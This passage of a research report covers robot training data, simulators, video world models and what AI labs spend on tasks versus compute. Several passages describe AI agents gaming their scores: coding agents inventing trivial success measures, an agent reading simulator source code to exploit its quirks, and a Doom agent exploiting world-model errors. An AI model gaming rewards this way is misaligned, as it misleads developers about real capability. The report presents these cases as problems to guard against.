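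These are simple jobs, such as folding boxes and opening jars, and Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Even 99% may be too low for a factory, because GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds and would fail about three times an hour at that rate. Success rates are also much lower when a model has no robot data for the task. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained on 14,600 hours of robot data completed 20.0% of attempts at 20 real tasks it had not been trained on, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%.

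### Reinforcement learning on physical robots

A robot that only imitates people gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It can learn to recover by attempting the task and getting a score, as software agents do, but each attempt takes real time. If an attempt and the preparation for the next one take three minutes, a robot can make 20 attempts an hour. At that pace, 100 robots working nonstop would need about 16 months to make 64 attempts at each of 365,000 tasks, the number of open agent tasks.

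Resets are a large part of the problem. A software container can be reset exactly, but someone has to crumple the towel again or clean the coffee machine, and the objects never end up in quite the same place. Attempts are therefore harder to compare, since one may have had an easier start. Motors and grippers also wear out, and Yao warned that one failure can destroy parts or even the whole robot. AgiBot shares the work among about a hundred robots that learn together, according to 董, and claims a 99.99% success rate on an electronics production line.

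The American company Physical Intelligence uses a method called Recap to help robots learn more from each attempt. The robot starts with skills learned from demonstrations and then works by itself. Copying all of its own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so an expert takes over by remote control to show how to correct them, and training favours the better actions. The robot learns which actions were better or worse from the final result. People still have to judge whether many of the attempts succeeded, so a shortage of graders affects robots too.

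Physical Intelligence (2025) reports in *π∗0.6* that Recap more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes for a factory and made espresso for 13 hours. Physical Intelligence has since developed a method for training robots on the most delicate part of a job, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw, with only minutes or hours of practice. The method needs few attempts because it relies on earlier training for the rest of the robot's skills.

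The home-robot company Sunday takes a similar approach with its ACT-2 model, which learns from recoveries after failures in the company's own facilities. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that the model folded clothes successfully 778 times, a 99.1% success rate. Sunday found that improvements from this practice carried over to unfamiliar homes more easily as its pretrained model got stronger. If so, a large set of human recordings also makes each hour of robot practice more useful.

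### Driving

Cars avoid most of these difficulties. A robot taxi records data from its cameras, steering, acceleration and braking while it carries paying passengers. It has only a few controls and mostly has to avoid touching anything, whereas a robot hand has to control friction and pressure. Goldberg cites Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several US cities, as an example of a company that uses data from its working robots to improve them and teach them related skills, such as merging on highways.

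Most of those data come from ordinary driving. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 taxis drives 300 kilometres per car per day, and a hazard such as a mattress falling from a truck occurs once every 10 million kilometres. The fleet would cover about 330 million kilometres a year and record the hazard about 33 times. If a developer divides those cases by weather, light and speed, each group will contain very few. Doubling the fleet would add about 33 cases a year, along with another 330 million kilometres of mostly routine driving.

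Waymo's remote workers guide its cars through unfamiliar situations, and their interventions probably help identify the useful moments in the driving data. But a company can't recreate a near-crash on a public road to test whether braking earlier would have worked. Failures in package sorting, by contrast, are rarely dangerous. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, Ambi's 22 years of data would include more than half a million failures.

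## Simulated physical worlds

A simulator can repeat a near-crash or a dropped glass as often as a developer wants, and a single graphics processor (GPU) can produce years of robot practice in a day. Skills practised this way often work on real robots for walking or for moving rigid objects around a known workspace. Soft objects and clutter are harder because their behaviour depends on details that simulators get wrong. Another kind of simulator learns from video how a scene changes, but it has little basis for predicting events that nobody has filmed.

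In OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025), the MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal argues that training methods won't work as they are, and recommends letting a robot's neural network practice tasks repeatedly in a virtual world.

### How a physics engine works

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every object and the angle of every joint. It moves time forward in small steps, often a few thousandths of a second each. Suppose a simulated robot pushes a 300-gram mug across a table. At each step, the engine does the following:

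1. It converts the robot's latest command into a force at each motor.
2. It checks which objects touch, such as the gripper and the mug, or the mug and the table.
3. It calculates the contact forces that stop objects from passing through each other. Friction can resist sliding with a force of at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction.
4. It adds up the forces on each object and updates its motion:

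new velocity = old velocity + (force ÷ mass) × time step

new position = old position + new velocity × time step

If the robot relies on cameras, a renderer then generates the images they would capture. The robot uses these images to choose its next command, usually once every several steps.

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the mug starts to slide when the push exceeds 1.47 newtons. A push of 1.6 newtons moves it about 21 centimetres in the first second.

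A towel takes much more calculation to simulate than a rigid object because its parts can move separately. The engine has to divide it into many small pieces and work out how each one stretches and bends. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely used simulator that handles cloth and other soft bodies this way. The simulator can also model depth cameras, laser scanners and touch sensors.

### Years of practice in a day

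Older simulators ran on CPUs and kept sending data to and from the GPU that ran the neural network. *Isaac Lab* runs both the simulation and the neural network on the GPU. A developer builds one scene, and the software copies it thousands of times and updates all the copies together. In Isaac Lab's predecessor, this approach cut training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, report up to 730,000 steps per second on one consumer GPU for simulated walking robots and human figures. Suppose each step covers 0.02 seconds, which is how often their controller chose an action on a real robot:

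730,000 steps × 0.02 seconds = 14,600 simulated seconds per second

The simulator produces 14,600 days, or 40 years, of practice per day. With 4,096 copies, each would run about 3.6 times faster than real time. If each step covered only 0.005 seconds, the total would fall to 10 years per day.

Training is slower on tasks that involve handling objects. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports speeds for several of these tasks on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The last column again assumes 0.02 seconds per step.

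| Simulated task | Steps per second | Simulated years per day |
|---|---|---|
| An arm picks up a cube | 140,000 | 7.7 |
| Two arms insert a peg | 121,000 | 6.6 |
| A hand turns a cube to a set position | 76,000 | 4.2 |
| An arm picks up a cube, with commands that set the hand's position | 38,000 | 2.1 |

At these speeds, robots would no longer be short of attempts. Making 64 attempts at each of 365,000 tasks would take one real robot 133 years, or 100 robots 16 months. One GPU could simulate the same practice in roughly two and a half to nine weeks.

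But somebody would first have to build the scenes. MIT's SceneSmith uses AI agents to turn a text description into a furnished room, with a mass and friction for each object. According to MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*, a single scene can take multiple hours. At an assumed three hours each, 365,000 scenes would take 125 years of computing, almost as long as the simulated practice. A large company could afford this, because many tasks can use the same scene and many computers can build scenes in parallel. Still, robots in simulation have the same imbalance as software agents, with plenty of rollouts and far fewer environments.

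### The gap between simulation and reality

Lorica (2026) explains in *I changed my mind about world models* that a policy can succeed in simulation but fail on a real robot because of small errors in friction, weight, stiffness or contact. For example, if the coefficient of friction between a 300-gram mug and a real table is 0.6, it takes a push of 1.77 newtons to move the mug. A robot that learned in simulation to push with 1.6 newtons wouldn't move it.

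*Domain randomisation* gives each copy of the scene different physical properties, so that the real ones probably fall somewhere within the training range. Al-Hafez and colleagues' software can vary gravity, friction, mass, the behaviour of the joints and the noise in the robot's sensors. For robots with cameras, developers also vary lighting, colours and textures. Training then maximizes the average reward over all these settings:

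average over settings ξ of (expected reward of the policy in a simulator with settings ξ)

If the friction coefficient μ varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.8 across the simulated copies, a fixed push of 1.6 newtons moves the mug in only about half of them. To do better, the policy has to push harder if the mug stays still, up to 2.4 newtons on the roughest table. That policy should also work on the real table, even though nobody measured its friction.

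Randomising over a wide range may make the policy slow or overcautious, because it must cope with many conditions it will never meet. Randomisation also covers only what the simulator treats as variable. If the simulator models a mug's handle as rigidly attached, varying the friction does not prepare the robot for a handle that comes loose.

### Walking compared with handling objects

Legged robots have benefited most from simulation. In The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG*, Goldberg describes immense progress in walking robots and drones, which he credits to better motors and hardware as well as simulation. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a policy with domain randomisation and ran it on a real AgiBot humanoid, which completed a 43-second whole-body motion in a single demonstration, but they give no success rate.

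Simulation works well for walking because most of the relevant physics is in the robot's own body, and its developers know the mass and shape of every part. The floor is usually hard, and the feet touch it in only a few places. The controller can also correct a slightly wrong step a fraction of a second later. Handling objects is less suited to simulation because the robot has to deal with things its developers never measured, and it can't undo a mistake such as dropping a glass.

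Developers are now trying to extend simulation to finer work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA's efforts to simulate gears, cables and small components. The newest version of NVIDIA's Isaac Lab can use Newton, an open-source physics engine that models cloth, cables and hands with many joints. NVIDIA reports that, in one test of camera-guided handling, training ran up to 2.5 times as fast as in the previous version.

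Skills for handling rigid objects already transfer fairly well from simulation to real robots. Ambi's package-sorting robots learned to grasp by repeating thousands of simulated movements, according to Ambi Robotics' *IN THE NEWS*. *CaP-X* (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write robot programs, scoring its attempts in simulation. On a real arm, the model's programs lifted a cube in 84% of attempts and stacked cubes in 76%. The programs call the same vision and movement tools in simulation and reality, so the model doesn't have to learn how a simulated camera image differs from a real one.

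### Simulations built by coding agents

Coding agents can now do much of the work of building a simulation and learning from it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GaP*, describe a system that writes and improves a robot's program without human demonstrations of the task. For making popcorn, the robot has to turn on a stove, move a pan onto the burner, take it off again and turn off the stove. The system works as follows:

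1. One agent divides the job into parts. Other agents write a program for each part from a library of 51 skills, such as finding an object or planning a grasp.
2. The system builds a simulation from 3D models of the objects and runs the program on many random layouts at once.
3. The agents look for the cause of each failure, such as a gripper that never touched the pan, and change the program.
4. The system tests each change on 100 new layouts and rejects it if the program becomes slower or less reliable.

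The first popcorn program succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts. In the fourth round, the agents worked out that the robot should hold the pan by its handle, and the final program reached 94%. Practice took up to two and a half hours. The table compares simulation with a real arm on this task and two grocery tasks.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Find a grocery item and put it in a basket | 97% | 25 of 25 attempts |
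| Pack six grocery items | 97% | 28 of 30 items |
| Make popcorn | 94% | 18 of 20 attempts |

The real results match the simulated ones well, but with only 20 attempts, a program that succeeds 18 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The conditions were also favourable. Chen and colleagues gave the system exact models of the objects and their range of starting positions, so it needed no domain randomisation. They leave soft objects and moving targets for later work. The grocery program was also slow, completing 124 simulated orders an hour, while industry expects about 500 items an hour.

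The system needed no new demonstrations, and it reduces the data needed for each new job. It still depends on data collected earlier, because some of its skills are vision and grasping models that other developers had already trained on large datasets.

It also needs a score. O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, summarizes an IEEE Spectrum article on this group's research as showing that agents write the reward functions. In *GaP*, however, the reward is part of the task that people define, and it combines success with speed:

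reward = w₁ × success + w₂ × (success rate ÷ time per attempt)

Chen and colleagues warn that coding agents sometimes cheat by inventing trivial measures of success, which is a good reason to keep the score away from the agents. The researchers' system makes this cheating harder by using separate agents for writing and testing.

A second project, *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for 3D models. In its experiment, one robot arm holds a bar while the other wipes off a marker stripe with a sponge. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each built a simulation of the task from a smartphone video in about an hour. The researchers then varied the sponge's stiffness and generated 30 layouts. Over 14 rounds of changes to the robot's program, the share of the area wiped clean in simulation rose from 0% to 100%, and the program also worked on the real robot.

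One real-world attempt failed because the wiping pushed the bar's support out of place. The agents had fixed the support to the table in the simulation, so varying the sponge and the layout could not have prepared the program for this. After an agent saw a video of the failure, it changed the simulation to let the support move, and the new version reproduced the bar shifting and tipping. This is a promising way to improve a simulator with very little real data, but the evidence covers a single task, and the group judged the simulation's match with reality mainly by eye.

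Agents can also learn the quirks of a simulator instead of the physics. Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026), in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, had Claude Fable 5 write a program that pushes a T-shaped block into position. The program succeeded in 100% of simulated attempts, compared with 62.5% for a neural network trained on 200 human demonstrations. Part of that advantage came from reading the block's exact position from the simulator, while the network worked from images. A version of the program that used images still reached 97.2%.

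The agent later extended the program to all 26 letters, with a success rate of 99.4%. While doing so, it read the simulator's source code to find out why some shapes failed. A real table has no source code to read, so Xie and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit features of a simulator that are missing or different on a physical robot. They tested the programs only in simulation.

The whole project cost about $1,500 to $2,000 in model use and took 221 hours. Robotics Center estimates that a person can record 15 to 25 demonstrations of tabletop work an hour, so 200 demonstrations would take 8 to 13 hours. For one shape, human data would probably be cheaper. The agent's approach makes more sense for 26 shapes, which would take a person more than 200 hours to demonstrate at the same rate.

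*PyRUA-Dex* (2026) applies a similar method to two-handed work. Eight agents explore a task in simulation, each with its own layout, and share what they learn. The system condenses their attempts into one program that runs on the real robot without a language model.

Tests on real robots are still necessary. Lorica reports that Ambi's agents analysed 500 events from the company's package-sorting robots and proposed three improvements in about ten hours. In ten days of tests at customers' warehouses, two of the three made the robots slower. The third added 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents improve policies directly on physical robots, and a system resets the scene and checks the result after each attempt.

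### Video world models

A physics engine needs the shape, mass and friction of every object. A video world model learns from recordings how a scene changes, so nobody has to supply these numbers. Developers train it on video together with the action at each moment, such as a steering angle or a key press. It learns a probability for each possible next frame:

p(next frame | earlier frames, actions so far)

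An agent can then practise inside the model. The agent receives a frame and chooses an action, the model predicts the next frame, and the cycle repeats. Another network usually estimates the reward. At 24 frames per second, a minute of practice takes 1,440 predictions, and errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, can generate a world from a text description at 24 frames per second and keep it consistent for a few minutes.

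Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested how well such practice carries over in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play and then practised only inside its own world model. It found diamonds in only 0.7% of attempts in the actual game, but no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone, and the task can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

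Robot makers also train policies starting from video prediction models. NVIDIA built its GR00T 2 model on Cosmos, its family of video world models, and trained it on data from robots and people, including 100,000 hours of first-person human video. Docca reports that GR00T 2 averaged 71% success on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. These results suggest that learning to predict how a scene will change reduces the need for robot data, but they don't isolate that effect, because GR00T 2 also learned from extensive data on human movement.

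### Agents that exploit a world model's errors

An agent trained in a world model gets its reward from the model's predictions, so it can learn to raise its score by causing wrong predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber documented this in *World Models* (2018). Their agent had to dodge fireballs shot by monsters in a version of the game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Inside the world model, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game.

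A setting called temperature controlled how random the world model's predictions were. At a low temperature the agent learned to cheat, and at a higher one the same tricks no longer worked reliably.

| Temperature | Average score inside the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agent with the best score in the imagined game had learned nothing useful for the real one. Adding randomness works for much the same reason as domain randomisation, since a policy that depends on one exact error in the simulation no longer scores well. Too much randomness makes training harder without making it more realistic. Developers also need some attempts in the real environment to find the best amount of randomness.

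### Whether a world model escapes the shortage

A world model can ease a data shortage by combining elements that appear separately in its training recordings, although it is still limited by what those recordings contain. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026 and built on Genie 3, generates camera and laser-scanner data for rare driving scenes. If the recordings include mattresses on roads, heavy rain and night driving, such a model can plausibly generate a mattress on a wet road at night. A fleet might need years to record enough of these cases.

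Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions almost as well when only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video included records of the player's actions as when all of them did. This could help in robotics, where such records are scarce.

The objection is much stronger for physical effects that the videos don't show. If few recordings show a car hitting a mattress, the model has little data for predicting whether the mattress slides away or gets caught under the wheels. Its prediction may look realistic and still teach the car to brake at the wrong moment. Forces are a similar problem, since video doesn't show them. A physics engine has the advantage here because the same equations apply to a mug of any weight, even an untested one, as long as the developer enters the weight correctly.

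Lorica doubts that learned world models are always necessary. In the sponge experiment, a language model and a conventional physics engine were enough, so companies developing world models need to show what their models add. Lorica thinks world models could still help by filling in physical behaviour that is hard to infer from a short video, or by generating variations for stress tests.

Some developers already combine the two approaches. Docca reports that the company MicroAGI trains GR00T 2 further with reinforcement learning in a physics simulation, which agents build and adjust automatically. The robot is learning to swap Ethernet cables, a job that involves a flexible object and a tight fit.

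## Data against compute at the leading AI companies

The leading AI companies spend much more on compute than on training tasks, but compute is easier to buy quickly. The best tasks take skilled people about a week each to write, and other skilled people have to check them. Models have still improved faster in 2026 than a well-known 2025 forecast implied. A shortage of tasks probably affects which skills a model gains more than how fast it improves at software.

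### Prices for tasks and environments

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. If 200 tasks share a copy, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500.

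The price also depends on whether the buyer's rivals may train on the same tasks. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

Copies of websites are a small expense for the largest buyers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent and can reuse them for later models. Three hundred would cost about $6 million. Quality is a bigger problem. A researcher at one AI lab told Barber and Denain that developers often have AI write copies that are too buggy to train on.

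Good coding tasks are expensive. In July, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that leading companies would pay $5,000 or more for one decent coding task. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI industry. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese summary of the firm's podcast from the same month, 许 puts the price of the best coding tasks above $10,000. Barber and Denain's range covers all fields, so comparing it with these figures doesn't directly measure a rise in prices, though a rise would make sense because tasks have to get harder as models improve.

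### Compute for each task

Mechanize's figure of $2,400 in compute per task comes from a short calculation by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

This was a forecast for mid-2026. When they made it in August 2025, attempts in the most advanced training were, in their experience, about 100,000 tokens long, which gives $480 over a task's lifetime. They expected the length to grow fivefold in a year.

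The $15 is the price customers paid for output from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is the right cost to use for a company that could have sold the same computing time to customers, but running the chips costs less. According to 许, SemiAnalysis's analysts think Anthropic keeps at least 85% of what it charges developers for API access to its models. At an 85% margin, compute priced at $2,400 costs $360 to supply.

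The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also arrived at a lower number. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guessed that a long attempt costs between 10 cents and $1. With Mechanize's 320 attempts, a task would use $32 to $320 of compute.

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize argue that companies should spend about as much on a task as on the compute to train with it, because a poor $100 task would waste the compute. They predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Greenblatt thought this was at least ten times too high for an average environment. Prices for coding tasks in July 2026 match the prediction, but nobody has published an average price for all the tasks that companies use. Mechanize also expected companies to move away from automatically generated tasks, but DeepSeek has moved toward them.

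### Company budgets

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026, which was about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 amount. Anthropic's figure is about 5% of OpenAI's, although Anthropic is the smaller company.

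Both kinds of spending have grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, though the figure doesn't separate research from serving customers.

For data, 许 reports that SemiAnalysis expected the leading companies' reinforcement learning budgets to total well over $10 billion in 2026. Vendors' known revenue covers only part of this. Kan and colleagues put the three largest vendors (Mercor, Surge and Handshake) at $1 billion or more a year each and several newer ones at about $100 million. Rapid growth in vendors' revenue or tasks that AI companies make themselves would have to account for the rest, so the $10 billion figure is uncertain. Chinese companies seem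 to buy much less. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, including spending on products other than environments.

A single training run costs much less than these totals suggest. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the company later confirmed this count includes reinforcement learning. Assuming a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so a billion dollars would pay for about seven such runs. Compute takes up so much of the budget because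 companies also need it for experiments and to serve customers.

The disclosure also lowers the estimate of how many tasks a company needs under Mechanize's earlier method, which assumed 6 × 10²⁶ operations for reinforcement learning alone. With no more than a sixth of that compute, the corrected requirement falls from between 3,700 and 8,700 working years of tasks to at most about 600 to 1,450. The open agent tasks come to about 180 working years if each takes an hour. A commenter replying to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more compute than its other models.

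Outsiders can't check how much data the companies have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, which cover AI's share of research work, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute, but not the number or cost of training tasks.

### Why money doesn't bring more tasks at once

Mercor's experts logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, which Kan and colleagues equate to 4,800 people working full-time. Their average pay had just passed $100 an hour. At $100 an hour, $1 billion would pay for 10 million hours, or about a year of work by all of Mercor's experts at that quarter's pace, before any fee for Mercor.

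One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another company could earn more if it could write more tasks without lowering their quality. A researcher at a smaller lab said managers have to keep contractors motivated, stop them from handing the work to a language model, and make sure someone has really verified each task.

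Besides knowing the subject, a task writer has to find something that a leading model usually gets wrong, describe it fairly and write a grader that the model can't cheat. To find out how hard the task is, the writer runs the model on it many times, then revises the task and tries again. Mechanize pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, according to Kan and colleagues. That comes to about $8,000 in salary per task.

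Trying to make a task hard can also make it unrealistic. Kan and colleagues criticize a task from OpenAI's GDPval that asks for a travel schedule and gives more than 1,000 words of instructions. They point out that a person could have made the schedule in less time than it took to write the request. In a real office, much of the difficulty would be finding the details in emails and messages.

Checking tasks takes similar skills to writing them. When OpenAI audited 138 suspicious coding tasks, at least six engineers reviewed each one. Even if each engineer spent only an hour, at $100 an hour, the review would cost $600 per task, as much as some vendors charge for a whole task. A company that hires more writers without more reviewers will probably get more faulty tasks.

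In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that occasional contractors can't do this work well, and that the unwritten knowledge of specialists is now the bottleneck. Their company, Mechanize, employs such specialists, so they have an interest in the claim, but Meta is also moving specialists onto this work. In May 2026 it announced that about 3,000 of its engineers would build tasks and environments full-time. At Mechanize's pace, they would produce about 150,000 tasks a year, or two fifths as many as Prime Intellect's open collection contains. A large company can therefore expand its supply of coding tasks within months if it takes enough engineers off other work, but few AI companies could do the same with doctors or accountants.

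Private code is valuable for the same reason. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just to get another code repository to build environments from. This fits He and colleagues' finding that agents improve more when developers add new repositories than when they add variants of old ones.

### Greenblatt's argument about the trend

In 2025, some observers thought companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that progress would jump once they got good ones. Greenblatt disagreed. He expected better environments to matter a lot, but thought the existing rate of progress already depended on such improvements.

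Greenblatt's argument starts from the fairly steady trends in AI progress, which comes from many separate advances. Progress would slow without new advances, even though each one can look big enough to the people who make it to speed up the trend. Greenblatt thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the gains in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements to them would help continue the trend.

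The main counterargument was that companies had neglected environments until then. Greenblatt replied that any extra effort on environments would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Progress would speed up only if environments were a much better use of the money than everything else, and he saw little public evidence for that.

He also calculated how much companies could afford. He estimated that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in total in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. A twentieth of OpenAI's budget could easily reach $1 billion. The table shows his calculations, with an added row for the July 2026 coding price. The last two columns use a rate of $100 an hour for experts and Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task.

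| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Expert time per task | Compute to train on them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 1 hour | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 10 hours | $2.4 billion |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 50 hours | $480 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 hours | $240 million |

Whether data or compute is the tighter limit depends largely on the price of tasks. A company that bought 10 million tasks at $100 each would have to spend more on compute to use them than OpenAI's projected research budget for 2026. If it bought 100,000 tasks at $10,000 each, training on all of them would cost about a quarter as much as the tasks. At the prices companies now pay for good coding tasks, the tasks cost more than the compute needed to train on them, even by Mechanize's high estimate of compute.

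### The forecast and what happened

Greenblatt also considered whether AI models could soon remove the limit by building good environments themselves. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environment, so a model would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected models to reach that level around 2028, and to help people build environments well before then.

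Models have since improved faster than that forecast implied. The length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

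METR's figure is for 50% reliability and Greenblatt's is for 80%, so models haven't necessarily reached his threshold. If the length at 80% reliability is about a fifth of the length at 50% (an assumed ratio), it is now about 5.4 hours. Reaching 24 hours would take a little over two more doublings, or about eight months. That would be in mid-2027, roughly a year ahead of his forecast.

Models already do much of the work of building environments, though people still do a lot of it. DeepSeek's agents build and repair whole coding tasks, and generated tasks can cost less than a dollar. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model's ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect". If models could write tasks as useful as the best human ones, companies would have little reason to pay $5,000 for a human-written task or assign 3,000 engineers to write tasks.

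The faster progress also makes it harder to accept Greenblatt's main argument as it stands. He extrapolated the trend to month-long tasks in three years. Starting from about two hours in mid-2025, this implies that task length doubles every five to six months, much slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. Better environments may have caused some of the difference, but so may several other factors.

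METR attributes 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also had a strong reason to increase its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

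In the formula, doubling compute alone makes progress about 37% faster, and doubling labour alone makes it about 46% faster. The formula has no separate term for tasks or environments, and the work of building them counts as labour. Even if the formula fit well, it would not show how much a shortage of tasks slowed progress.

Another possible explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. On a general index of ability, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved steadily. That pattern would fit Greenblatt's view that later improvements in environments keep a trend going. But large-scale reinforcement learning needs both compute and tasks, so the timing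 doesn't show which of them made the difference.

### Evidence about data and compute in 2026

DeepSeek makes the strongest public case for data. It attributes V4.1-Flash's gains after pretraining to better tasks and environments, and considers work on these much more rewarding at present than work on new algorithms. This is good evidence that a company can make large gains by improving its tasks.

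DeepSeek's results are weaker evidence that tasks were scarcer than compute, because DeepSeek increased the number of attempts along with the number of tasks and published no comparison that held compute fixed. It also merged models from separate training runs and continued training from the result, which brought further gains. The model's scores kept rising as training went on, whereas a hard limit on data should have stopped the rise.

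Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's own trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. This suggests that compute was an important limit at Google, but organizational investment could include people who build tasks. Google may also have less trouble getting environments than its rivals. Kourabi and Patel point out that it already owns Sheets, Docs and Maps, and knows how hundreds of millions of people use them.

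METR's results show that data scarcity hasn't stopped rapid progress on long software tasks. Progress might still have been faster with more data, and a shortage may be holding models back in other domains. Training tasks are most plentiful and easiest to grade in software, so a shortage should appear there last.

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but improvement on measures of the models' abilities hasn't sped up to match. One possible reason is that later training couldn't keep up because it lacked either tasks or compute. Another is that loss is a poor guide to ability. Researchers don't agree on the explanation.

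### Skills outside the training tasks

Even if companies have enough tasks to keep improving their models at coding, they may not have enough to improve them at everything else. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord predicted that reinforcement learning would bring narrower gains than pretraining, because each attempt provides so little information. He cites Google DeepMind's early agents for Atari video games. Training an agent on one game usually made it harder for it to learn another, so the company found a good way to train agents for individual games but did not produce one that could play games in general.

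Ord contrasts this with pretraining, which covered thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind. Models that scored better on one test therefore tended to be better at untested skills too, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. He expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes up more of training.

Controlled experiments partly support him. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics hardly improved performance on code or science. A founder also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well as training on other tasks. DeepSeek's training on code and search did not improve general tool use, but its training on varied tool-use tasks helped with unfamiliar tools. Training on command-line tasks also helped Wu and colleagues' model fix bugs. Skills seem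 to carry over to new software when the work is similar, but much less to different kinds of work.

The results from general-purpose models are broader but harder to interpret. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general index of ability. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI used one pretrained model, GPT-4o, for all its main releases over 18 months, and that its gains came from later training.

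These gains are too large and varied for reinforcement learning to be useful only on a few narrow tasks. But an index can rise because companies train on tasks like those in it, so these scores don't directly test Ord's prediction. Anthropic also used different settings for different evaluations. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, which replies to another of Ord's essays, warns that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and says the training has probably become more efficient since o3.

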